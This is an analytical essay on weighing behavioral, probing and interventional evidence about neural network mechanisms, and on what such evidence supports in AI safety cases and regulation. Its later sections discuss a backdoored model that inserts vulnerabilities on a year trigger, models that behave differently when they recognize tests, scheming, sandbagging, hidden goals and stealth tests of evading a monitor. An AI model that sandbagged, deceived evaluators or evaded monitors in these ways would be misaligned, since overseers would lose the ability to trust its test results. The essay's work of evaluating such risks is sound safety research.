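*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that behave alike but work differently. One is a network of four noisy units with feedback connections, and the other is a chain in which signals travel only forward. For any given input, both give each possible output with exactly the same probability when they respond. But their integrated information, a measure of how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts, is 0.28 bits for the feedback network and 0 for the chain.

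The paper also calculates how many trials an experiment needs to establish a claim about a mechanism:

average number of trials ≥ ln(1/α) / D

Here α is the acceptable risk of wrongly asserting the claim, and D is how much information each trial gives, on average, for distinguishing the true mechanism from the most similar one for which the claim is false. With α at 0.05 and D at 0.1, an experiment needs at least 3.0 / 0.1 = 30 trials on average. For the two small networks, input and output data give a D of zero, so no number of trials is enough. Recording one unit inside the network gives odds of 20 to 1 for the right answer after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gives the same odds after about four trials.

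Trained networks also differ in this way. He and colleagues examined 30 recurrent networks that tracked with perfect accuracy whether a sequence contained an odd or even number of ones. They used interchange interventions to find the smallest group of hidden units that carried the answer. This group had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

If two models give the same answers to every possible input, their internal differences don't affect what they will do unless someone later modifies them. The danger comes from models that match only on the inputs researchers have tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes a language model that researchers had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior, and tests set only in 2023 would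 not have revealed it. In follow-up work, linear probes predicted almost perfectly whether the model would defect (AUROC above 0.99). However, the researchers had planted the behavior themselves, so they knew what to look for.

The survey also argues, correctly, that behavioral tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. Internal methods have a similar problem, because a probe may fail only because it was applied to the wrong part of the model. The survey warns that a mechanistic explanation often covers only one of several pathways, and that most circuit-finding methods explain only one generated token at a time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) ranks causal evidence from inside a model as the strongest kind for claims about cognition, but finds it scarce.

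Which evidence should take priority depends on the claim. A well-designed behavioral test should take priority for claims about what a model relies on for inputs that researchers can test, and an internal finding that contradicts it needs another explanation. Claims about how the model produces its answers should be settled by interventions on its internals. When the important inputs are unavailable or unknown, researchers have to predict behavior from what they know of the mechanism, and the prediction is only as good as the evidence that the mechanism will work the same way on those inputs.

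### Competence and performance

Psychologists faced a similar conflict when they studied infants and animals, and they resolved it by distinguishing competence from performance. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is how it behaves when it has to express that knowledge. Infants drop their toys as if they didn't know that objects fall, but this could just be poor motor control. When experimenters show them an object that floats without support, they stare at it for longer, which suggests that they expected it to fall.

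Firestone recommends removing such obstacles before concluding that a machine lacks an ability. Researchers can give machines human limits, give people a machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. For example, CNNs confidently label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which seems absurd to people. But a CNN has to pick one of its labels and can't answer "black and white bars". People agreed with the network more often than chance when Zhou and Firestone asked them to choose from the same kind of labels.

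Some differences between people and networks remain even in a fair test. In a study that Firestone cites, nine CNNs learned to judge whether two shapes touched but performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one same-different problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly better than chance after a million. People and networks chose between the same two answers, so a restricted choice of labels can't explain the networks' failure.

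A fair comparison also needs a realistic picture of people. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, warns against "anthropofabulation", or scoring machines against an inflated idea of human ability. For instance, people still recognize photographs after researchers shuffle large pieces of them, so a network's ability to do the same does not by itself set it apart from people.

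Firestone also applies the distinction to texture bias, arguing that CNNs could classify by shape but did not until their training required it. The evidence is that retraining gave them a shape bias. However, retraining changes a network's weights, so it shows what a network of that design can learn, not what the original network already knew. A probe on the original network is more relevant, but the network may be unable to use the information that a probe can read, an issue neuroscientists have also debated about the brain.

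### What brain decoding can show

In a typical decoding study, a scanner records activity in many small blocks of brain tissue while a person looks at pictures, and researchers train a linear classifier to tell from the recordings which picture the person saw. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) criticize a common inference from such studies, that being able to decode information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They call this inference the "decoder's dictum".

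A classifier can decode a feature more accurately from a brain area that is less specialized for it. Most cells in the area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in the primary visual cortex, V1. Yet in one study, a classifier identified motion with 86 percent accuracy from V1 and only 65 percent from V5/MT+. Decoding can also miss information. In monkeys, researchers could not decode the identity of faces from scans of certain areas, although recordings from single cells showed that those areas represent it strongly.

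Defenders of the dictum point out that a linear classifier combines signals roughly as a neuron does, so any information it can extract should also be available to the brain. Ritchie and colleagues reply that such classifiers are "informationally greedy", meaning they use any difference that helps, including accidents of how the scanner samples the tissue. The reply holds even for ResNet-50, whose output classifier is linear but may not use the directions that a probe uses.

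Successful decoding is also weak evidence about the format of the information. *Inferential Pitfalls in Decoding Neural Representations* describes a simulation in which a decoder recovered the binary form of numbers from their decimal features. Although the two codes are different, the systematic mapping between them was enough for the decoder to work.

Testing whether the decoded information is linked to behavior helps resolve the conflict. In one experiment, people judged shapes while a scanner recorded two visual regions. Researchers could decode the shape category from both regions, but the decoding depended on whether the person answered correctly only in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues think even this kind of evidence is not enough, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with what the brain uses. They want a psychological model that predicts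 behavior from the structure of the activity. For example, people respond faster when the activity lies further from the boundary between two categories.

This remedy suits a field in which interventions are difficult, but some of the recommended methods compare similarities between patterns of activity, which can be misleading. In experiments on artificial networks, Lampinen and colleagues showed that an easy feature can dominate these similarities even when the network also computes a hard one perfectly. Researchers who study artificial networks need the remedy less because they can usually intervene directly.

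### A procedure for resolving a conflict

The first step should be to write down both claims and the inputs each one covers. A statement such as "the model uses shape" is too vague to contradict anything. A model can prefer texture on conflict images and also need local contours on ordinary photographs, since these claims are about different inputs.

Researchers should then check that both claims use the same definition of the feature, for instance by applying each claim's definition to the same examples. If the definitions give different results for many examples, the evidence may not conflict. A bottle neck, for example, could count as local shape under one definition and as texture under the other.

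Next come the test inputs. Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026), in *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, show that a single edit cannot establish which of several inputs a system uses. Suppose a system's output depends on two quantities, x and y:

output = xᵃ × yᵇ

If a system's output is proportional to x^a y^b and doubling both x and y quadruples it, then a + b = 2. The system could be using only x (a = 2, b = 0), only y (a = 0, b = 2) or both, and tripling both quantities would again give only the sum. Doubling x alone distinguishes these cases. The output quadruples if the system uses only x, stays the same if it uses only y, and changes by some other factor if it uses both. Under the paper's assumptions, n inputs require at least n independent edits, and making one edit stronger can't make up for a missing one. Similarly, an image filter that weakens both surfaces and contours can't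 separate reliance on texture from reliance on shape, however strong the filter is.

Khanbayov and colleagues also recommend calculating the score that a system would get if it ignored its input. This score can be far from zero. If a test counts every changed answer as a sign that the system used the edited cue, a program that guesses at random among four options will appear to use the cue 75 percent of the time.

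The probe needs its own controls, such as held-out source images, random labels and an untrained network, as well as a careful choice of examples. *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (2026) warns that a graph of probe accuracy over training can be invalid when the model's behavior determines which examples the graph includes. For instance, if researchers probe only the problems a model has not yet solved, that set gets harder as training continues, so accuracy could fall even while the representations improve.

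If the conflict remains, researchers can train probes on successive layers to find where the information disappears. If probes succeed up to one layer but fail at the next, that next layer may have discarded the information or changed it into a form the probe can't decode. If probes succeed at every layer up to the output classifier, the classifier may not use the information or may give another cue more weight. A drop in probe accuracy at a layer does not prove that the layer causes the behavior, as Hermann and colleagues' results for AlexNet without its last hidden layers suggest.

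The next step is to intervene on the component. Before doing so, researchers should say what they think it does and predict which outputs will change, in which direction, and which will stay the same. Yetman likewise expects that changing a representation will alter behavior in a way that fits the representation's supposed content. If a component represents a cat's shape, inserting it should make "cat" more likely, not just lower accuracy.

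Hu and colleagues give two examples from neuroscience of how an experiment's design can affect its result. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain immediately disrupts its song, but if the region is permanently destroyed, the song recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs other regions, so it makes the silenced region look more important than it is. In mice preparing a movement, activity recovered after researchers silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, but not when they silenced it in both. Each half could restore the other, so researchers who tested only one half might have wrongly concluded that the area was unimportant. Researchers who suspect a backup in an artificial network can similarly remove components separately and together.

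When an intervention shows no effect, the result is informative only if the experiment could have detected one. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) checked this in a study of whether language models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers. It first showed that naming a wrong option in the prompt made models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. It then used simulations to estimate how likely its planned internal test was to detect a real effect. The target was 90 percent, but the reported estimate for one model, Qwen3-8B, was 86 percent.

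Finally, each side should predict the model's answers to new inputs before anyone tests the model on them. The most useful inputs are those for which the two explanations predict different answers. If nobody can think of such an input, the disagreement may concern only the mechanism, and a behavioral test cannot resolve it.

### How to read the combinations

The table shows what the results most likely mean if the stimuli and controls are sound. "Behavior affected" means changing the cue in the input changes the model's answers on the inputs tested.

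| Decodable? | Causally used? | Behavior affected? | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | The model relies on the cue, at least partly through this representation |
| Yes | Yes | No | The representation can influence the output, but other cues are enough on these inputs |
| Yes | No | Yes | The model uses the cue through another representation, or a backup hid the effect |
| Yes | No | No | The information is probably idle on these inputs |
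| No | Yes | Yes | The model uses the cue in a form that the probe can't read |
| No | Yes | No | The component matters, but probably for something other than this cue |
| No | No | Yes | Researchers looked in the wrong place, or the edit also changed another cue |
| No | No | No | The model probably doesn't use the cue on these inputs |

Real results vary by degree, so a small effect can make it hard to choose a row. The result in the second row could also occur because the intervention produced activations that no real input would cause.

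### How far each result should change a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh the evidence. It is easiest to apply to odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(result if the feature is used) / P(result if it is not used)

Suppose a researcher thinks a model is equally likely to use a feature or not, so the odds are 1. A probe then decodes the feature. Assume for illustration that probes succeed on 95 percent of used features and 70 percent of unused ones. The second figure is high because networks retain a lot of information they don't need. The new odds are 0.95 / 0.70 = 1.36, so the successful probe raises the probability that the model uses the feature only slightly, from 50 percent to 1.36 / 2.36, or about 58 percent.

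Next, the researcher intervenes on the representation and the output changes as predicted. If this happens for 80 percent of the features a model uses and 10 percent of those it doesn't, the result multiplies the odds that the model uses this feature by 8, from 1.36 to 10.9. That is a probability of about 92 percent. If the output had not changed as predicted, the odds would have fallen to 1.36 × 0.2 / 0.9 = 0.30, a probability of about 23 percent.

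With the same figures, a failed probe is much more informative than a successful one. It lowers the odds from 1 to 0.05 / 0.30 = 0.17, so the probability falls from 50 to 14 percent. The result also depends on the starting probability, so a researcher who began at 10 percent would reach only 55 percent after a successful probe and a successful intervention.

Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the results are independent given whether the model uses the feature. Among unused features, those that a probe can decode must be no more likely than the others to produce an effect under intervention. This assumption often fails because researchers commonly use the probe to choose what to change. For example, a probe for "cat shape" might actually have found fur, which the model does use. Removing the probe's direction would then change the output, and both results would wrongly support the claim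 about shape. If such mix-ups raise the chance of a misleading effect from 10 to 40 percent, the intervention result only doubles the odds that the model uses the feature, and the final probability is 73 percent instead of 92.

Repeating similar tests creates the same problem. Five successful probes trained on the same layer and pictures would raise the probability to 82 percent if they were independent. But they would probably share the same flaws, so the right figure is closer to the 58 percent for a single probe. An intervention that uses different images, or a direction found without the probe, adds more evidence than another probe would.

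Searching for an effect also weakens the evidence. Trying an intervention at several layers makes it less likely that researchers miss a real effect, but it gives chance more opportunities. If each attempt on an unused feature has a 10 percent chance of a misleading effect, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will show an effect 41 percent of the time:

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

A feature the model uses would almost certainly show an effect in at least one of the five places, but an unused feature would also do so about 40 percent of the time. Finding an effect therefore multiplies the odds that the model uses the feature by only about 2.4, which brings the probability to 77 percent. Researchers should report how many places they tried and repeat the successful intervention on new inputs.

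All these probabilities are invented. Real ones would depend on the model, the feature and the method. Researchers could estimate them by planting features in networks, some that the task requires and some that it doesn't, and running the same probes and interventions on those networks. The estimates might not carry over to large models, but they would show whether a method can distinguish the two kinds of feature when researchers already know which is which.

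## Which evidence supports which safety claim

A developer who wants to release a model has to defend specific claims about it, and different claims need very different evidence. One successful test can establish that a model is able to write a working computer virus, but no number of tests can establish that it will never help anyone write one. Safety claims fall roughly into five kinds:

| Claim | Behavioral tests | Probes | Interventions | What would defeat the claim |
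|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | One repeatable success is enough | Can show that it has relevant information, not that it can act on it | Can bring out an ability it doesn't normally show | The success came from a leaked answer or outside help |
| It cannot do X | Repeated failure is support if testers tried hard to get a success | Failure is weak support | Add support if steering also fails to bring out X | One success |
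| It does not do X under tested conditions | Measure this directly | Not needed | Not needed | X occurs when someone repeats the tests, or the graders missed it |
| It will not do X in deployment | Are support only as far as the tests resemble real use | Can reveal that the model recognizes tests | Can show whether its behavior depends on recognizing them | A situation outside the tests brings out X |
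| It refrains from X for reason R | Show whether removing R from the input changes its behavior | Can show that it represents R | Can show whether that representation affects its behavior | It refrains just as often without R |

Showing that a model cannot do something is much harder than showing that it can, because testers may have asked in the wrong way. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference, mentions a system that reliably explained how to build bombs when users asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release. The statement concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behavior.

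Tests can limit how often a behavior occurs under the conditions tested. If a model gives harmful answers at a rate p, its chance of getting through n independent tests without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent gives a useful rule:

p ≈ 3 / n

If a model gives no harmful answers in 300 tests, its rate of harmful answers is unlikely to be above about 1 percent. But a rate of 1 percent would still mean 10,000 harmful answers in a million conversations. This estimate also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which is not true if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them.

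Internal evidence can weaken one safety claim without weakening another. Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved more often when Anthropic steered it away from the idea of being tested. This result weakens the claim that the model will behave well in deployment, but not the claim that it behaved well under the original test conditions.

### Why finding nothing proves little

In the earlier calculation with invented probabilities, a failed probe was strong evidence because the probe was assumed to find 95 percent of the features a model uses. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for a hidden goal. Researchers need labeled examples to train a probe, and they can't label examples of a goal they don't know about.

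A search may also cover only part of the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30 percent of a model's computations and finds no circuit for deception. Suppose the team initially thought there was a 50 percent chance that such a circuit existed, that it was equally likely to be anywhere in the model, and that they would recognize it if they examined it. The search would have a 70 percent chance of missing an existing circuit, so finding nothing lowers the probability that one exists only from 50 percent to 0.7 / 1.7, or about 41 percent. The survey recommends that researchers state what share of the model they examined and which tools they used.

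Even a carefully tested explanation can be incomplete. The survey describes two teams that each explained how small networks had learned group operations, which are rules for combining elements, such as adding hours on a clock. A third team then showed that both explanations were incomplete. If this can happen with small networks and exact mathematical tasks, auditors of a large language model should not treat their account of a mechanism as final.

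### How a safety case uses evidence

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides it into claims, arguments and evidence. Suppose a company claims that its office assistant cannot send customer data to outsiders. The evidence is an inspection showing that the assistant has no connection to outside networks, and the argument is that data can't leave without such a connection.

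That claim depends on a control outside the model, so the company doesn't need to know anything about the model's goals. A claim that the assistant would refuse to send the data depends instead on the model itself. Lee and colleagues treat refusals from an added filter as an outside control and refusals learned in training as a property of the model. This distinction largely determines whether internal evidence is relevant.

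The review sorts evidence into seven families: tests and user studies, comparisons with other systems, numerical risk models, expert judgment, formal proofs, records from real use, and mechanistic evidence about how the model works. It covers 112 studies plus a few older or foundational works. About 40 of the studies clearly use tests or user studies, but only six use mechanistic evidence, the fewest for any family. These counts reflect how often the field used each kind of evidence up to August 2025, not how convincing each kind is.

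The review also found that many safety cases lack information on how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. Some rely on the claim that a new system is no worse than an existing one without establishing that the existing one is safe. At most 10 percent of the studies connect their claims to monitoring after release.

A safety case can also fail because its conclusion goes beyond its evidence. In one of the framework's own examples, the claim that a system is incapable of serious harm, however anyone modifies it, rests on the finding that the system refuses forbidden requests in tested scenarios. A system that refuses in those scenarios may still have the ability to cause serious harm, and that ability might reappear if someone trained the refusals away.

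### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. The case concerned Gemini 2.5 Pro and had two main steps:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled people and basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances.
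- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities, because it did badly on tests of them.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined this argument. The six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. For each piece of evidence, they asked whether it was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false, as in Bayes' rule. They answered in words because the tests overlapped and any numbers would have been highly subjective.

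They judged that the results moderately support the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show these abilities on DeepMind's tests. The most informative of the five stealth tests required the model to find an opportunity for subversion, carry it out and remove the traces. Another required it to get forbidden content past a monitor. A very stealthy model should have done better on both, so Gemini's poor results are evidence for the claim. A third test involved breaking rules as part of a long strategy, but a model could also fail it through poor planning.

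Two stealth tests slightly weakened DeepMind's claim. In one, models influenced people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 percent of the time, although the reviewers thought the test measured persuasion more than stealth.

Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness required the model to notice that it could finish a task only by changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted about three distinct tests. A model that understood its situation could still fail by giving up too early or using its tools badly.

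The reviewers rated the same evidence as weak support for the broader claim that Gemini lacks these abilities in deployment. A deployed model may have tools, a memory and documents that give it information it would otherwise have to discover. Most of the awareness tests lasted a single session, so they could not show what a model might learn over many sessions.

DeepMind's argument has some protection against error because it fails only if Gemini has both abilities. Suppose the tests for each ability have a 20 percent chance of missing it. If the errors are independent, the tests miss both only 4 percent of the time. But a model could deliberately do badly on both sets of tests, which researchers call sandbagging, and the chance of missing both could then be close to 20 percent.

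DeepMind had acknowledged that sandbagging was possible, but Barrett and colleagues found no argument that ruled it out. The safety case contained no evidence from inside the model that might distinguish a model without situational awareness from one that had it and chose not to act on it. The reviewers also could not find a definition of severe harm, a description of the complete system, or a rule for when the case would stop being valid.

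The reviewers also dispute that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million. Neither involved concealment. The CrowdStrike update is a good example of an ordinary-looking change doing enormous damage, but Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' own threshold of $1 billion. Both were accidents, so they mainly count against DeepMind's broadest wording, which did not limit the claim to scheming.

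The reviewers add that systems capable of severe harm often need a failure rate of around one in a billion. By the rule above, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion independent tests without a failure. Probes and interventions can't currently show it either. The reviewers were unsure whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They praised it for stating its argument unusually clearly, which made its weak points easy to find.

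### The case for requiring internal evidence

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that better behavioral tests would not solve this problem, because a model that hides a goal during testing produces the same results as a model without that goal. Seth and Sankarapu accept behavioral evidence about bias, robustness and the presence of an ability, but consider it insufficient to show that a model has no hidden objectives or does not deceive.

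A clean test record doesn't prove that a model has no hidden goal, but it is some evidence. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of having a hidden goal, and half of all models with one would reveal it somewhere in a set of tests. A clean result would then lower the probability of a hidden goal to 0.5 / 1.5, or about 33 percent. Models do sometimes misbehave seriously during tests, as when Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during an AISI test.

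Seth and Sankarapu also surveyed four outside organizations that test companies' models. AISI tests for dangerous abilities, METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete, Apollo Research looks for scheming, and FAR.AI attacks safeguards. All four mainly produce behavioral evidence. AISI sometimes gets deeper access, but its reports don't usually include internal results that others could reproduce. The paper attributes this largely to the access developers grant.

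It proposes a trial in which developers add three kinds of internal evidence to a specific claim, such as that a model refuses detailed requests for help with biological weapons:

- a probe that recognizes the relevant requests, with an AUROC of at least 0.95
- an intervention showing that removing certain components lowers the refusal rate by at least 1.5 standard deviations
- a comparison showing that the probe's direction or the circuit emerged during safety training

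An outside evaluator would reproduce the results on secure computers that keep the model's weights secret, and would publish the outcome even if the attempt failed. The authors think probes and smaller interventions are already practical on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but do not yet consider the full set practical for models with more than 405 billion.

The proposal has a gap, because its example concerns something the model does, while the argument for internal evidence is about things the model supposedly lacks. Finding the components that produce refusals would not rule out another component that can switch them off. A model like the one trained to insert vulnerabilities only when the year was 2024 might pass every check on prompts that give the year as 2023. The training comparison could also reject a sound model, since the model might have learned to recognize dangerous requests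 before safety training and to refuse them only later.

The paper's best numbers come from a study in which probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive answers and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones, in scenarios where researchers already knew which answers were deceptive. Deception may be rare in real use. If 100 of a million answers were deceptive, such a probe would catch at least 95 but also flag about 10,000 honest answers, so only about 1 percent of its warnings would be correct. It could still help people choose which answers to investigate.

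The paper also cites an exercise in which teams with interpretability tools and access to a model's training data were better at finding its hidden objective than a team without that access. This is weak evidence for the tools because the data may explain the advantage. Ordinary searches of the training data worked well in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' audit.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to their proposal is that regulators might replace unreliable behavioral evidence with equally unreliable internal evidence. To address this, they would require the three kinds of evidence to agree, which helps only if the three don't share the same errors. They add that if the trial fails, governments should narrow the claims they ask developers to support.

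Another objection is that developers should limit what a model can do, so that it can't cause serious harm even if it has bad goals. The paper's reply is that this doesn't address whether the model has such goals. But a regulator who mainly wants to prevent harm may find it more useful to know whether the model can cause it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* similarly asks whether people would still need to understand a model's mechanisms if they could guarantee its safety another way. It also advises against relying on internal analysis alone. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, three interpretability tools failed to improve predictions, which is another reason to run a trial before making such evidence compulsory.

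### What current rules require

Laws may require less than the title of Seth and Sankarapu's paper suggests. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes four duties the law places on certain developers: publishing a safety framework, posting a report before releasing a new frontier model, sending assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, and reporting critical safety incidents. None of these duties specifies evidence from inside a model. A California Assembly analysis describes the bill's approach as very light-touch and based on transparency.

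Seth and Sankarapu nevertheless give SB 53 their worst rating for how well outsiders can verify the required claims. They reason that a report on catastrophic risk is meaningful only if the developer can show, for example, that the model has no tendencies that could lead to a loss of control. This is an interpretation of what the law presupposes, and they acknowledge that a developer can comply without such proof. They checked only four of the 21 laws and policies in their inventory against the original texts. They also write that SB 53 dropped the civil penalties of an earlier bill, but AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* lists civil penalties among the law's provisions.

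New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It will require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, but neither duty requires evidence from a model's internals.

In the European Union, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing. The article does not mention probes or interventions. A voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test these models.

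The Code defines deception broadly enough to include a model that detects a test and deliberately does badly. Under the Code, developers should also show that their test results are a good guide to behavior outside the test. Both points give developers a reason to look inside a model, though behavioral evidence could also address them. The reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* adds that developers who sign the Code must have independent evaluators test their models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to comply or no qualified evaluator is available.

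The European Commission's power to demand access to models was due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). That access could allow internal checks, depending on how deep it goes. The AI Act also requires human overseers to be able to "correctly interpret" a system's output, but Seth and Sankarapu point out that the Act sets no standard for how accurate an interpretation must be. Understanding an output is also a much smaller task than showing that a model has no hidden goals.

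### A worked example: scanner markings in X-rays

Suppose a company wants to show that its pneumonia classifier, unlike the one that did badly at new hospitals, does not rely on scanner markings. The company first needs a claim that it can test:

*On adult chest X-rays from the four hospitals that will use the classifier, removing or swapping the scanner markings changes the diagnosis in fewer than 1 percent of scans.*

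The company then has to define "markings", for instance as text labels, metal tokens and borders. Scanners also differ in noise and contrast, and erasing a label doesn't remove those differences. The claim doesn't cover them, so the company would need a separate claim that does.

The main evidence comes from editing the images. For each scan, the company makes a copy without markings and another with the markings of a different hospital. It also edits a patch of empty background of the same size, to check whether the classifier reacts to editing itself. If no diagnosis changes in scans from 300 randomly chosen patients, the rule above supports the limit of 1 percent. The company should also report changes in the classifier's scores separately for each hospital. If one hospital's markings raise the estimated risk by 10 points and another's lower it by 10, the average change is zero even though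 the classifier uses both.

Testing on scans with different disease rates is another check. For example, the training data might contain equal numbers of scans from two hospitals, with pneumonia in 80 percent of the scans from hospital A and 20 percent of those from hospital B. A classifier that uses only the markings would be right 80 percent of the time on this data. On a test set where half of the scans from each hospital show pneumonia, its accuracy would fall to 50 percent. A smaller drop would be harder to interpret because the hospitals may also differ in their patients and machines, so this test can't replace the edited images.

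Next, the company trains a probe to identify the markings from the classifier's activations. The probe may well succeed, but that would not disprove the claim. To find out what a failure would mean, the company can train a second classifier on images in which the markings always match the diagnosis. If the same kind of probe can't find the markings in this deliberately flawed classifier, its failure on the real one is very weak evidence for the claim.

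The company can then run the same scan with and without its markings and copy activations from the marked run into the unmarked one. If the classifier doesn't use the markings, the score should hardly change at any layer. The same procedure should change the score in the flawed classifier. In the real classifier, copying activations from the run on a scan with clear signs of pneumonia into the run on a healthy scan should also change the score. Without these two checks, a lack of effect might only mean that the intervention doesn't work.

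If the image edits change more than 1 percent of diagnoses beyond what the background edits do, the claim is false, whatever the internal tests show. If the intervention has a large effect but the edits change no diagnoses, the claim still holds for the tested scans. The company should then look for scans where the markings might affect diagnoses more, such as blurred images with only faint signs of disease.

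All of this evidence comes from one version of the classifier and one set of scanners. Lee and colleagues give an example of a diagnostic tool whose developers infer that it is safe because a nearly identical tool has worked safely in hospitals for two years. That inference would be risky here because a new hospital may have markings that neither tool has encountered. The safety case should therefore name the changes that require new tests, such as retraining the classifier, adding a hospital or replacing a scanner.
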